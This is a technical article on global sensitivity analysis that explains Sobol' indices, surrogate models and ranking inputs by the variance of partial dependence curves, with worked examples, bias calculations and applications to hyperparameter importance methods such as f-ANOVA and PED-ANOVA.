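# Ranking inputs by the variance of their partial dependence curves: global sensitivity analysis with surrogate models

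## Output variance, surrogate models and average effect curves

Global sensitivity analysis measures how much each uncertain input of a model contributes to the uncertainty of its output. The model can be a simulator, such as a program that computes airflow over a wing, or a statistical model fitted to data, such as one that predicts house prices from neighbourhood features. Analysts mostly use it to find the inputs worth measuring better, or the inputs that contribute so little that they can be fixed at one value, as Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) describe in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*.

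A full analysis can take many thousands of runs of the model. A common shortcut is to fit a fast approximation to the model, plot how the average output changes with each input, and rank the inputs by how much their curves vary. This ranking is easy to compute, and under some conditions it agrees exactly with the standard measure. But it can also be wrong, sometimes badly, and the curves alone don't show when this happens.

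### One input at a time, or all of them together

An engineer has a simulator with ten uncertain inputs that takes an hour per run, so two weeks of computing time allows a little over three hundred runs. The engineer can assign each input a probability distribution over its plausible values. If the inputs vary according to those distributions, the output varies too, and its variance, the *output variance*, is the quantity to explain. Uncertainty analysis estimates how widely the output spreads, and sensitivity analysis then divides that spread among the inputs. Saltelli and colleagues complain that modellers often conflate the two, and that economists commonly say "sensitivity analysis" when they mean a check on how robust a prediction is.

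The smallest plan needs only 21 runs. The engineer sets every input to its best guess, then moves one input to its lowest and highest values and returns it to its best guess before moving the next. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of work on valuing flexible investments, still describes this as the simplest and most common form of sensitivity analysis. The method is attractive because only one input moves at a time, so any change in the output must come from that input.

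Those 21 runs cover very little of the input space. Saltelli and colleagues picture the possible input combinations as a cube with sides of length one. Moving one input at a time from the centre never leaves the sphere that touches the cube's faces. That sphere fills about half of the cube in three dimensions but only a quarter of one percent in ten. The runs lie on a cross inside the sphere, so over 99.75% of the cube stays unexplored. This hardly matters if the model is linear, but otherwise the answer can depend on the starting point. Suppose the output is the product of two inputs, Y = X_1 × X_2, and the best guess for both is zero. Moving either input alone leaves the output at zero, so the engineer concludes that neither has any effect. Starting from (1, 1), the engineer would find that both affect the output.

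A global analysis varies all the inputs at once, over their whole distributions, which takes many runs. According to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), the standard variance-based measures need on the order of r(p + 2) runs, where p is the number of inputs and r is the size of the basic random sample. With ten inputs and a sample of 1,000, that is 12,000 runs, or five hundred days on the engineer's simulator.

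### Surrogate models

The usual solution is a *surrogate model*, also called an emulator or metamodel. It is a fast approximation of a slow or unknown system, fitted to a limited number of runs or observations. The engineer spreads the three hundred runs evenly over the input space, fits a flexible function to the results, and from then on evaluates that function, which takes a fraction of a second.

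Four families cover most of the practice:

- Polynomial chaos expansions are weighted sums of polynomials. The polynomials suit the distribution of the inputs, in the sense that under that distribution they are uncorrelated with each other and each has variance one (apart from the constant term).
- Gaussian processes start from a probability distribution over functions and condition it on the runs. For every new point they give a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty.
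- Tree ensembles, such as random forests and boosted trees, combine the predictions of many decision trees. They cope well with large data sets, though their predictions move in steps.
- Neural networks are common where the inputs are numerous. *Structured Neural Chaos* (2026) is a recent design in this family made specifically for sensitivity analysis.

The number of runs a surrogate needs depends on the model family. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, recommend Gaussian processes for roughly 10 to 100 runs per input, and Bayesian versions of trees or regression splines for 100 to 1,000. By this guidance, a Gaussian process suits a study with 300 runs and ten inputs, which has 30 runs per input.

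Francom and Nachtsheim also measured how many model runs a surrogate can save. They tested a model of material strength with ten uncertain parameters, which computes the stress in a material under a given strain. The model is fast enough to run two million times, so they could obtain near-exact sensitivity measures directly with the Fourier amplitude sensitivity test (FAST), which is based on a frequency analysis of the output. A spline surrogate fitted to 1,000 runs gave matching results, while FAST was unreliable with that many runs. The surrogate remained the most accurate option until the number of runs reached the tens of thousands, where FAST overtook it. The test covered only one model at one fixed temperature, strain and strain rate, and a rougher function would need more runs. Sensitivity measures computed from a surrogate also apply to the simulator only as far as the surrogate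 is accurate.

People who explain machine-learning models sometimes also use the word "surrogate" for a simple model, such as a small decision tree, fitted to the predictions of a complicated one. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, use the word only for a data-driven stand-in for a simulation. The definition above is slightly wider than theirs because it also includes models fitted to observations of a system that nobody can simulate.

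In a sensitivity analysis of a simulator, the analyst chooses the input distribution and where to run the simulator, and can run it again wherever the surrogate looks doubtful. None of this is possible with observational data. The house-price records are fixed, with noisy prices and correlated neighbourhood features. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, call independent inputs extremely rare in data of this kind. The analyst also has no true function to check the fitted model against. A sensitivity analysis of that model explains how it produces its predictions, but conclusions about actual house prices require a further argument.

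### Splitting the output variance

Suppose now that the inputs are independent, as they can be in a simulation study. Any function f of p inputs with finite variance then splits into a constant, a term for each single input, a term for each pair, and so on up to a term that involves all p inputs:

f(X) = f_0 + Σ f_j(X_j) + Σ f_jk(X_j, X_k) + … + f_12…p(X_1, …, X_p)

This is the Sobol'–Hoeffding decomposition, also known as the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). The constant f_0 is the average output. The one-input term is what knowledge of X_j adds to that average, f_j(X_j) = E[f | X_j] − f_0. The two-input term is what remains of the average output given both X_j and X_k after subtracting the constant and the two one-input terms:

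f_jk(X_j, X_k) = E[f | X_j, X_k] − f_j(X_j) − f_k(X_k) − f_0

Higher terms follow the same pattern. Terms with two or more inputs are *interactions*, which capture how the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Ten inputs give 1,024 terms in total, most of which are usually negligible.

The terms have a property that makes the decomposition useful. Averaged over any one of its own inputs, each term other than the constant comes to zero. Now take two different terms and multiply them. At least one input appears in one of the terms and not in the other; averaging the product over that input first gives zero, and so the whole average is zero. The terms are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the output variance:

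Var(f) = Σ Var(f_j) + Σ Var(f_jk) + … + Var(f_12…p)

The argument averages over one input while the others stay put, and this is where it needs independence.

Two measures follow. The *first-order index* of an input is the share of the output variance that belongs to its one-input term:

S_j = Var(E[f | X_j]) / Var(f)

By the law of total variance, Var(f) = Var(E[f | X_j]) + E[Var(f | X_j)], so S_j is also the share of output variance that disappears, on average, once somebody learns X_j. The *total index* looks at the matter from the other end. It is the share of output variance that remains, on average, when every input except X_j is known:

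T_j = E[Var(f | all inputs but X_j)] / Var(f)

When the inputs are independent, T_j equals S_j plus the shares of all interactions that involve X_j. T_j is therefore never smaller than S_j, and the two are equal only when X_j has no interactions.

If Y = X_1 × X_2, with both inputs independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average of Y is 1/4 and the average of Y² is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so the output variance is 1/9 − 1/16 = 7/144. When X_1 is known, the average of Y is X_1/2, and subtracting the overall average gives the one-input term X_1/2 − 1/4. The term for X_2 has the same form, and subtracting both terms and the overall average from Y gives the interaction term.

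| Part of Y | Term | Variance | Share of output variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X_1 alone | (X_1 − 1/2)/2 | 1/48 | 3/7 |
| X_2 alone | (X_2 − 1/2)/2 | 1/48 | 3/7 |
| Interaction | (X_1 − 1/2)(X_2 − 1/2) | 1/144 | 1/7 |

Each first-order index is 3/7 and each total index is 3/7 + 1/7 = 4/7. The definition of the total index gives the same value for X_1. When X_2 is known, the variance of Y is X_2²/12. Its average over X_2 is 1/36, and dividing this by the total variance of Y, 7/144, gives 4/7. The first-order indices sum to 6/7 because they leave out the interaction, and the total indices sum to 8/7 because they count it twice, once for each input.

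The same example shows why polynomial chaos expansions are popular for this work. For a uniform input, the first suitable polynomial is √3(2x − 1), and the product equals 1/4 plus three terms with coefficients 1/(4√3), 1/(4√3) and 1/12. Squaring those coefficients gives 1/48, 1/48 and 1/144. *A tree-based Polynomial Chaos expansion for surrogate modeling and sensitivity analysis* (2025) notes that an analyst who has fitted such an expansion can get the indices from its coefficients with no extra computation.

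In Francom and Nachtsheim's material-strength model, the sixth input alone accounts for about 70% of the output variance, the third for about 10% and the seventh for about 5%. The interaction between the third and sixth inputs adds 6%, and the interaction between the sixth and seventh adds 3%. Two of the ten inputs contribute nothing on their own.

The first-order index has the same formula as the correlation ratio that Karl Pearson proposed in 1905. Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024), who begin *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* in that year, trace the decomposition to a 1948 idea of Hoeffding's, which Efron and Stein developed in 1981. The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' applied it to computer models. In *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, Sobol' (1990) proved a decomposition theorem and gave an estimation method. Most citations use the date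 of the English translation, 1993.

In *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, Sobol' (2001) looked back on the indices as "more or less evident" and saw the breakthrough in the algorithm, which needs only values of f. The algorithm runs the model at a random point, runs it again with the same X_j and fresh random values for the other inputs, and multiplies the two outputs. The average of many such products, minus f_0², estimates the variance of the one-input term. For the product example, the estimate converges to the correct value, 1/12 − 1/16 = 1/48. The total index came into general use through *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models* by Homma and Saltelli (1996), who wanted a single number for an input's effect together with all its interactions.

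### Average effect curves

A sensitivity index is a single number, so it does not show whether the output rises or falls with an input, or whether there is a threshold. Machine-learning researchers used plots to study the shape of these effects. Friedman (2001) proposed the partial dependence plot in *Greedy function approximation*, the paper that introduced gradient boosting machines, to interpret predictors built from many small trees.

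The *partial dependence curve* of an input is the model's average output as a function of that input, with the other inputs drawn from their own joint distribution regardless of its value:

PD_j(x) = E[f(x, X_−j)]

Here X_−j stands for all the inputs other than X_j, and the average is taken over their whole distribution, whatever the value of x. Friedman contrasted this with the conditional average E[f | X_j = x], which uses only the values of the other inputs that occur together with x. He preferred the partial dependence curve because the conditional average also includes the effects of other inputs that vary with X_j. The two averages are the same when the inputs are independent.

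Greenwell (2017), who wrote the R package *pdp* for drawing such curves, gives the procedure for a fitted model and a data set:

1. Choose a value of the input from a grid.
2. Copy the data set and write that value into the input's column in every row, leaving the other columns alone.
3. Compute the model's prediction for every row and take the average. This is one point on the curve.
4. Repeat for the other values in the grid, and join the points.

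One of Greenwell's examples is a data set of 506 census tracts around Boston, in which the average number of rooms per dwelling takes 446 distinct values. Computing the partial dependence curve at every value takes 446 passes over the data, or about 226,000 predictions. Greenwell suggests using a coarser grid. The full grid is still feasible with a fast model, but a simulator that takes an hour per run would need nearly 26 years.

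Step 3 discards the individual predictions. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed keeping them and drawing one line for each row. Each line, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, shows the model's output as one input varies and the others stay fixed at their values in one observed or sampled case. The partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves. In the product example, the ICE curves for X_1 are straight lines from the origin, each with a slope equal to that case's value of X_2, which lies between 0 and 1. Their average is the line x/2.

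That average is a fair summary, since every ICE curve is a stretched copy of it. Friedman pointed out that the shape of a partial dependence curve is fully informative when the input's contribution is added to, or multiplied by, a function of the other inputs, but it may not be in other cases. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations in which the slope of the output with respect to X_2 is −5 in about half of the cases and +5 in the rest, depending on the sign of a third input. When they fitted boosted trees to the data, the partial dependence curve for X_2 was nearly flat, while the ICE curves split clearly into a rising and a falling group.

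Many software manuals and papers say that a partial dependence curve displays the "marginal effect" of an input. The term means something different in econometrics, where a marginal effect is a derivative, the change in the outcome for a small change in one variable. In the partial dependence literature, "marginal" refers to the marginal distribution of the other inputs, over which the average is taken, and the "effect" is the height of the curve. In the product example, the average marginal effect of X_1 in the econometric sense is 1/2, while the partial dependence curve is the line x/2.

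Inputs can be ranked by their *partial dependence variance*, which is the variance of each input's curve over that input's distribution. Some software reports the square root, which gives the same ranking. A flat curve has zero variance. The line x/2 has variance 1/48, the same as the one-input term in the table above. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) equate the partial dependence variance with the variance of the one-input term in general for independent inputs.

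## The case for ranking inputs by partial dependence variance

The main argument for the ranking is this link with the one-input terms, which holds for independent inputs whatever the shape of the model. An analyst who has drawn the curves can get the first-order indices by dividing the variance of each curve by the output variance. The ranking also shows which input would most reduce the output variance if its value were known.

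### Why the two variances are equal

The conditional average E[f | X_j = x] weights the model's outputs by the distribution that the other inputs have when X_j = x. If X_j is independent of all the other inputs jointly, that distribution is the same for every x. Then

E[f | X_j = x] = E[f(x, X_−j) | X_j = x] = E[f(x, X_−j)] = PD_j(x)

The left-hand equality only inserts the known value x into the model. The middle one drops the condition, which independence permits, and what remains is the definition of the partial dependence curve. The variances over X_j must therefore agree as well:

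Var(PD_j(X_j)) = Var(E[f | X_j]) = S_j × Var(f)

The argument requires only that f have finite variance, so it holds for models with thresholds, steps and strong interactions. The other inputs can also depend on each other. If wind speed and wave height are correlated but steel strength is independent of both, the curve for steel strength still gives its first-order index.

The input must be independent of the other inputs jointly, not just of each one separately. Let X_1 and X_2 be the results of two fair coin tosses, each scored +1 or −1, and let X_3 be their product. Any two of these inputs are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. The model f = X_2 × X_3 always outputs X_1, so learning X_1 removes all of the output variance, and the first-order index of X_1 is 1. But X_1 does not appear in the formula, so its partial dependence curve is flat.

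Inputs are usually independent in simulation studies, where the analyst chooses their distribution, but rarely in observational data. Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* that partial dependence suits most surrogate models because they use runs spread evenly over the input space and assume independent inputs. They still recommend testing the inputs for independence first.

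### The expected fall in output variance

The first-order index of X_j is the share of output variance that learning X_j removes, on average. For independent inputs, the partial dependence variance is the expected reduction in output variance, so dividing it by the output variance gives the first-order index.

An engineer who can measure only one of ten independent inputs, and who wants the smallest expected output variance afterwards, should measure the one with the largest partial dependence variance. If the model has no interactions, the inputs' contributions to the output variance add up, so the rule extends to several inputs. For example, the best three inputs to measure together are the top three in the ranking.

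Learning an input's value lowers the output variance on average, but not for every value. In the product example Y = X_1 × X_2, learning X_1 lowers the variance from 7/144 to an average of 4/144. If X_1 = x, the remaining variance is x²/12, which rises from zero at x = 0 to 12/144 at x = 1 and exceeds the original 7/144 when x is above about 0.76. Learning X_1 therefore increases the output variance in almost a quarter of cases. The average is still the right guide because the engineer has to choose which input to measure before knowing its value.

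Some authors use the standard deviation instead. *Data-Driven Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard deviation of the curve as the unnormalised first-order effect, although strictly that effect is the variance. The choice affects how far apart the inputs appear, since an input whose curve has three times the standard deviation of another's accounts for nine times as much variance.

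### A measure of flatness

In *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018) arrived at the ranking differently. They fitted boosted trees to house sales in Ames, Iowa, a data set with 79 predictors, and drew the partial dependence curves. The curves for overall quality, neighbourhood and living area covered a wide range of predicted prices, while those for pool quality and the number of kitchens were nearly flat. They proposed scoring each input by how far its curve is from flat.

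For a numeric input with k distinct values in the data, the score is the sample standard deviation of the curve's heights at those values. For a categorical input, it is the highest point minus the lowest, divided by four, a rule of thumb for estimating a standard deviation from a range. In the Ames model, the top three inputs by this score were the same as those by the importance measure built into boosted trees, but neighbourhood and living area were in the opposite order.

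Greenwell and colleagues' main argument for the score is that it works for any model that can make predictions. Linear regression has t-statistics, tree ensembles have scores based on their splits, and neural networks have scores based on their weights, but these aren't on the same scale. The problem is worse for a stacked ensemble, in which a final model combines the predictions of several others, because each component may have its own importance scores and there is no logical way to merge them. A partial dependence curve requires only the ensemble's predictions. They also consider it an advantage that the analyst has to draw the curves first, and so sees the shape of each effect along with its size.

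The score is not quite the square root of the first-order variance, even when the inputs are independent. One difference is that the score counts every distinct value of an input equally, however often it occurs. Suppose that 98 of 100 houses have one kitchen, one has two and one has three, and that each extra kitchen lowers the average prediction by $10,000. The three points on the kitchen curve have a sample standard deviation of $10,000, but weighted by the number of houses, the standard deviation is only about $2,200. If the curve for living area has a standard deviation of $5,000, the score ranks kitchens above living area, although living area accounts for five times as much variance.

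This problem disappears when all the sampled values are different, as they normally are for a continuous input, because each value then represents one case. It returns if the analyst replaces the observed values with an evenly spaced grid. Suppose an input has an exponential distribution with mean 1 and its partial dependence curve is a straight line of slope 1. The true standard deviation of the curve is 1. The largest of 1,000 sampled values is about 7.5 on average, and a fine grid from zero to 7.5 gives a standard deviation of about 2.2, because the grid covers the sparse tail as densely as the crowded part near zero.

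The rule for categorical inputs causes a larger distortion. If a two-level factor splits the data evenly and its two partial dependence values differ by R, the true standard deviation is R/2, but the score is R/4. A uniformly distributed numeric input whose curve rises in a straight line by R has a standard deviation of R/√12, or about 0.29R, so it ranks above the factor even though the factor accounts for three times as much variance. For two levels, the rule is accurate only when the rarer level covers about 7% of the cases, and the score is too high when that level is rarer still.

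Partial dependence variance is the variance of the curve's heights, which are numbers, so an input's categories don't need an order. The first-order index doesn't need one either. Saves and colleagues keep the rule for categories because they think variance has no direct meaning for unordered values. Weighting each height by the frequency of its value or category removes both distortions and requires no extra model evaluations.

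### Tests on functions with known answers

The simplest test in Greenwell and colleagues' paper uses 1,000 observations from Y = 1 + 3X_1 − 5X_2 with very little noise, where both inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The true curves are straight lines with slopes 3 and −5. Their standard deviations are 3/√12 and 5/√12, or about 0.87 and 1.44, so X_2 should score 1.67 times as high as X_1. The estimated scores are 0.90 and 1.48, a ratio of 1.65. (The paper prints these two scores with the labels swapped, but its ratio is the right way round.)

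Greenwell and colleagues add that for a linear model the score is equivalent to the absolute t-statistic if the inputs are independent and uniform over the same range. The ranges don't have to match for the two rankings to agree. With independent inputs and a large sample, the standard error of a coefficient is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its input, so the absolute t-statistic is proportional to the absolute coefficient times that standard deviation. This product is the standard deviation of the partial dependence line. As the sample grows, the t-statistic keeps increasing, whereas the standard deviation of the line settles at a fixed value.

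A harder test uses a function that Friedman devised in 1991 and that has since become a standard benchmark:

Y = 10 sin(πX_1X_2) + 20(X_3 − 0.5)² + 10X_4 + 5X_5 + noise

Greenwell and colleagues simulated 500 observations with a noise variance of 1 and ten independent inputs, all uniform between 0 and 1. The last five inputs have no effect. They then fitted a neural network with one hidden layer of eight units. Its cross-validated R² was 0.94, close to the maximum of about 0.96 that the noise allows.

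One comparison tested the partial dependence score against two scores computed from a neural network's connection weights. The Garson score uses the weighted connections that link an input to the output. The Olden score multiplies the weights along each path from an input through a hidden unit to the output and adds the products. The partial dependence score ranked all five active inputs above the five inactive ones. Garson's score ranked the inactive input X_8 above the active input X_5, and Olden's ranked the inactive X_10 above the active X_2. A likely reason is that the weights alone do not determine how much the output changes, since a hidden unit can be on a flat part of its response curve. The partial dependence score avoids this problem because it uses only the network's predictions.

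Palar and colleagues later computed sensitivity indices directly from the function, without noise, inactive inputs or a surrogate. They print the function's last term with a minus sign, which turns its curve upside down but leaves the indices unchanged.

| Input | Term | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| X_1 | 10 sin(πX_1X_2) | 0.195 | 0.272 |
| X_2 | 10 sin(πX_1X_2) | 0.198 | 0.271 |
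| X_3 | 20(X_3 − 0.5)² | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| X_4 | 10X_4 | 0.348 | 0.348 |
| X_5 | 5X_5 | 0.086 | 0.086 |

X_1 and X_2 play identical roles, so the small differences between their scores are sampling error. The first-order indices add up to about 0.92, and the interaction between X_1 and X_2 accounts for most of the rest. X_3 shows why the variance of a curve is a better score than a correlation. Its effect is a symmetric valley, so its linear correlation with the output is zero even though its curve clearly varies.

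The partial dependence curve of X_1 is 10(1 − cos πx)/(πx) plus a constant. It rises by about 7.2 between x = 0 and x = 0.74, then falls slightly. X_1 and X_2 each have a strong average effect despite their interaction, which makes the Friedman function an easy test. The first-order and total indices rank the inputs in the same order, apart from the tie, so success here cannot show which index is the better basis for a ranking. The comparison with Garson and Olden also uses only one network, fitted to one simulated data set.

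Greenwell and colleagues used the same data to test an extension to pairs of inputs. For each value of one input, they computed the standard deviation of the joint curve along the other, then scored the pair by how much these standard deviations varied. The score correctly identified X_1 and X_2 as the interacting pair. In boosted trees fitted to the data, it found the right pair again, while an older statistic, Friedman's H, was highest for two pairs of inactive inputs. Seldon's *PartialDependenceVariance*, the documentation of a Python tool that implements both scores, describes the pair score as rather heuristic and warns that it can miss interactions. For example, if the inputs are two fair coins scored ±1, the output X_1 × X_2 is pure interaction, but the score is zero because the standard deviation along one coin is the same whichever way the other falls.

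The last example is an ensemble of boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and a linear model, which no model-specific score could cover. Automated software built it to predict the noise of an aircraft wing section in a wind tunnel, with an R² of about 0.96. Sound frequency scored 5.48, the thickness of the air layer on the suction side 3.34, and the other three inputs between 0.49 and 1.42. Squaring the scores shows that frequency has about 2.7 times the partial dependence variance of thickness. The example shows that the method is convenient, but it can't show that the ranking is correct because the true function is unknown.

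### Estimation error and cost

In practice the analyst estimates the curve by averaging over a finite number N of background cases, which supply the values of the other inputs. The estimated curve fluctuates around the true one, and these fluctuations add to its variance. The variance estimate is therefore too high on average, by an amount we can calculate from the decomposition of f.

Group the terms of f by whether they involve X_j:

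f = f_0 + f_j(X_j) + g(X_−j) + h(X_j, X_−j)

Here g collects every term without X_j, and h collects all the interactions that involve it. Suppose the analyst draws N independent background cases z_1, …, z_N and uses the same ones at every grid point. The estimated curve at x is then

f_0 + f_j(x) + average of g(z_i) + average of h(x, z_i)

The average of g is the same number for every x. It moves the whole curve up or down and has no effect on its variance. The average of h does depend on x. It is zero in expectation, so it is uncorrelated with f_j over repeated draws of the background cases, but its own variance is 1/N times the variance of h. That variance is the part of the output variance due to interactions with X_j, which is the total variance of X_j minus its first-order variance. The expected value of the estimate is therefore

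Var(f_j) + (T_j − S_j) × Var(f) / N

The variance estimate for an input without interactions has no bias, because one background case gives the exact shape of its curve. In the product example, the first-order variance is 3/144 and the interaction variance is 1/144, so the bias is 1/(3N) of the correct value, or 0.7% with N = 50 background cases. The random error is much larger, typically about 16% of the variance, because the slope of the estimated curve is the average of 50 sampled values of X_2.

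Bias matters most for inputs whose true curve is almost flat. Palar and colleagues test their methods on a function based on the example by Goldstein and colleagues:

y = 0.2X_1 − 5X_2 + 10X_2 if X_3 is positive, and y = 0.2X_1 − 5X_2 otherwise

All three inputs are uniform between −1 and 1. As in the original example, the rising and falling cases cancel, so the first-order variance of X_2 is zero. Its interaction variance is 25/3. With 100 background cases, the estimated variance for X_2 averages about 0.083, roughly six times X_1's first-order variance of 0.013. The expected estimate for X_2 drops below that for X_1 only with more than 625 cases. An analyst who wants to rank inputs by first-order variance would therefore get the wrong order from a small background sample.

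The analyst can estimate the bias from the individual ICE curves and subtract it, without running the model again. To get the estimate, the analyst subtracts each curve's own average from it, computes the variance among the curves at every grid point, averages these variances, and divides by N. The analyst should also use the same background cases at every grid point. With fresh cases at each point, the average of g no longer cancels, and the bias in the product example becomes four times as large.

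Drawing the curves takes one model evaluation for each combination of input, grid point and background case, so ten inputs, 20 grid points and 1,000 cases require 200,000 evaluations. Standard Sobol' sampling requires about N × (inputs + 2) evaluations, or 12,000 for ten inputs and N = 1,000, and it also gives total indices. Palar and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage of methods based on ICE and partial dependence curves.

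On a surrogate that needs a thousandth of a second per prediction, computing the curves takes a little over three minutes, so the difference rarely matters. The comparison at equal N also overstates the evaluations the curves need when a model is close to additive, because a single background case and 20 grid points per input then rank ten inputs accurately in 200 evaluations. With 200 evaluations, Sobol' sampling would have a base sample of only 16 and give very noisy indices. Parallel computing and a coarser grid also save time. Greenwell and colleagues propose using the deciles of an input's distinct values as the grid, but deciles of all the observations would follow the input's distribution more closely.

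### Hyperparameters

Hyperparameters are settings that the analyst chooses before training a machine-learning model, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. To find out which of them matter, researchers treat the training procedure, which can take hours per run, as a simulator with the hyperparameters as inputs and the trained model's accuracy as output. Partial dependence variance suits this problem because the analyst defines the range of each hyperparameter and can vary them independently.

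*An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance* (Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2014) introduced the method that dominated this field for a decade, usually called f-ANOVA. The method fits a random forest to the settings that an automatic search has already tried. It can compute the partial dependence curves from the forest without sampling, because each decision tree divides the space of settings into boxes and predicts a constant in each. The height of a tree's curve at x is a weighted sum of the constants in the boxes that contain x. Each box's weight is the share of the other inputs' space that it covers.

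A tree with two inputs, both uniform between 0 and 1, predicts 2 if X_1 is below one half. Otherwise it predicts 4 if X_2 is below one half and 8 if X_2 is above it. The partial dependence curve for X_1 is 2 on the left half and (4 + 8)/2 = 6 on the right, so its variance is 4. The curve for X_2 is (2 + 4)/2 = 3 on the left half and (2 + 8)/2 = 5 on the right, so its variance is 1. The total variance of the predictions is 6, so X_1 accounts for 4/6, X_2 for 1/6 and their interaction for the remaining 1/6. These averages are exact, so they have no bias from a finite background sample.

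Hutter and colleagues do this for every tree and average the shares. A forest's average prediction is smoother than a single tree's, so the averaged shares may differ from the forest's own shares. Hutter and colleagues also weight all values in a hyperparameter's range equally, so the results depend on the range the analyst sets.

One test of the method used a topic model for text, trained with 288 combinations of three hyperparameters. A forest fitted to 100 of these combinations closely reproduced the average effects across all 288. The number of documents processed at a time accounted for 65% of the variation in the model's predictive performance, and its interaction with the rate at which the algorithm forgets old information accounted for another 18%. The forgetting rate mattered most for running time, accounting for 54% of the variation, compared with 21% for the number of documents.

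They then applied the method to Auto-WEKA, a system with 768 hyperparameters, including the choice of learning algorithm. That choice was the most important hyperparameter in all five data sets they list, explaining 31% to 58% of the variance. In a program that solves logic problems, a single hyperparameter, which selects the rule for picking the next variable, explained 87% of the variation on one type of problem. On another type, the curve showed that a rule the developer had not expected to do well was clearly the best.

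Much of the variance came from settings that nobody would use. Hutter and colleagues therefore capped bad results at a threshold, so that only differences among good settings remained. For the optimisation program CPLEX on one benchmark, single hyperparameters explained 55% of all variation but 2% within the best quarter of settings. Most of the variance before capping came from hyperparameters that were best left at their defaults.

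*HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) takes this concern much further and argues that variance is a poor guide to what an analyst can gain from tuning. In a version of its example, one hyperparameter has two possible values and another has ten. Each adds 1 to performance at its best value and nothing otherwise, so tuning either brings the same gain. But if all values are equally likely, the variances are 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25 and 1/10 × 9/10 = 0.09, which makes the two-valued hyperparameter look almost three times as important. *HyperSHAP* therefore scores hyperparameters by the best performance that tuning them can achieve. The objection is correct for tuning, but it doesn't affect the interpretation of partial dependence variance as the expected fall in output variance.

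PED-ANOVA, a method from 2023, changes the output instead. In its simplest form, the output is 1 if a setting is among the best 10%, say, and 0 otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a top result given the value x of a hyperparameter is

P(top | x) = q × p_top(x) / p(x)

where q is the share of settings that count as top, p_top is the density of the hyperparameter among them, and p is its density among all settings. If the hyperparameters vary independently, this probability is the partial dependence curve of the new output. Its variance is q² times the Pearson divergence between the two densities, which measures how far their ratio departs from 1. The analyst can estimate both densities directly from the tried settings and needs no forest. PED-ANOVA can also restrict the whole analysis to a good region, but the hyperparameters are usually dependent there, and the method then uses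 conditional averages rather than partial dependence.

PED-ANOVA divides each variance by the sum of these variances over all hyperparameters, not by the output variance, which can be misleading. Suppose the best 10% of settings all have a learning rate in the lower half of its range and are spread evenly within it, and no other hyperparameter has an effect on its own. The learning rate then accounts for 11% of the variance of the new output, but its reported importance is 100% because the denominator excludes the variance due to interactions.

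In version 4.2.1 of Optuna, a widely used Python library for hyperparameter search, the default method for ranking hyperparameters was f-ANOVA, with a warning that it took over a minute on searches with more than 1,000 trials. The release notes for version 5.0 announce PED-ANOVA as the new default and give its speed as one reason.

Another reason is that the new version handles hyperparameters that exist only under certain choices, such as the number of layers when the algorithm is a neural network. Baba, Ozaki and Watanabe (2026) tested this case in *Conditional PED-ANOVA* with a switch c that decides whether the output equals x, which lies between −5 and −2, or y, which lies between 2 and 5. Low outputs are good. The switch accounts for 94% of the output variance, but f-ANOVA gave all three inputs the same importance when they discarded the cases in which an input was inactive. When they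 gave inactive inputs a default value, x and y were still equally important. They count this tie as a failure because y is irrelevant to anyone looking for the best settings. But the tie is correct for variance over the whole space, because x and y each vary over a range of 3 in half of the cases.

The choice of method matters in practice. *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (2025) compares f-ANOVA, PED-ANOVA and a score based on tree splits across seven tasks from the video game Doom. The rankings agreed statistically in only two tasks, and even in one of those, f-ANOVA gave a hyperparameter an importance of 0.33 while PED-ANOVA gave it 0.16. Such disagreement is expected because f-ANOVA measures what drives variation over all settings, while PED-ANOVA measures what separates the best settings from the rest.

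*From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) makes a different criticism of f-ANOVA, that its scores do not show whether to raise or lower a hyperparameter. No variance can show this, but f-ANOVA computes partial dependence curves to get its scores, and those curves do show the direction, at least on average.

Ranking by first-order variance is still used. *Random Symbolic Boosting* (2026), which presents a method for finding formulas that fit data, divides the variance of each hyperparameter's partial dependence curve by the total variance of the surrogate's predictions. Other researchers use the decomposition without a surrogate. *ExaTune* (2026) computes the share of variance that each hyperparameter explains alone over an exhaustively explored grid, and combines the resulting rank with ranks from a rank correlation and from the range of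 the average effect. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) studies the choices that researchers make when they analyse data, and applies the f-ANOVA decomposition to the actual results of every combination of choices. A complete grid makes the inputs independent, so the shares are exact first-order indices for a uniform distribution over the grid.

### Current software

For general use, the most direct implementation is the R package *vip*. Its vi_firm function returns the 2018 score, including the division by four for categorical inputs, according to *Variable Importance Plots*, the manual for version 0.4.6 (Greenwell and Boehmke, 2026). The manual warns that interactions can make the results misleading. Users can replace the standard deviation with another measure of spread, such as the median absolute deviation, which Greenwell and colleagues had suggested as a protection against outliers,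 but the score then loses its link with the first-order index. If a curve is flat over 60% of its grid points and then jumps, its median absolute deviation is zero however large the jump.

The Python library Alibi Explain offers the same score. By default it evaluates the curve at every distinct value in the data. Users can switch to an equally spaced grid, cut off the extremes, or supply their own grid points. Seldon also lists the neglect of interactions as a drawback.

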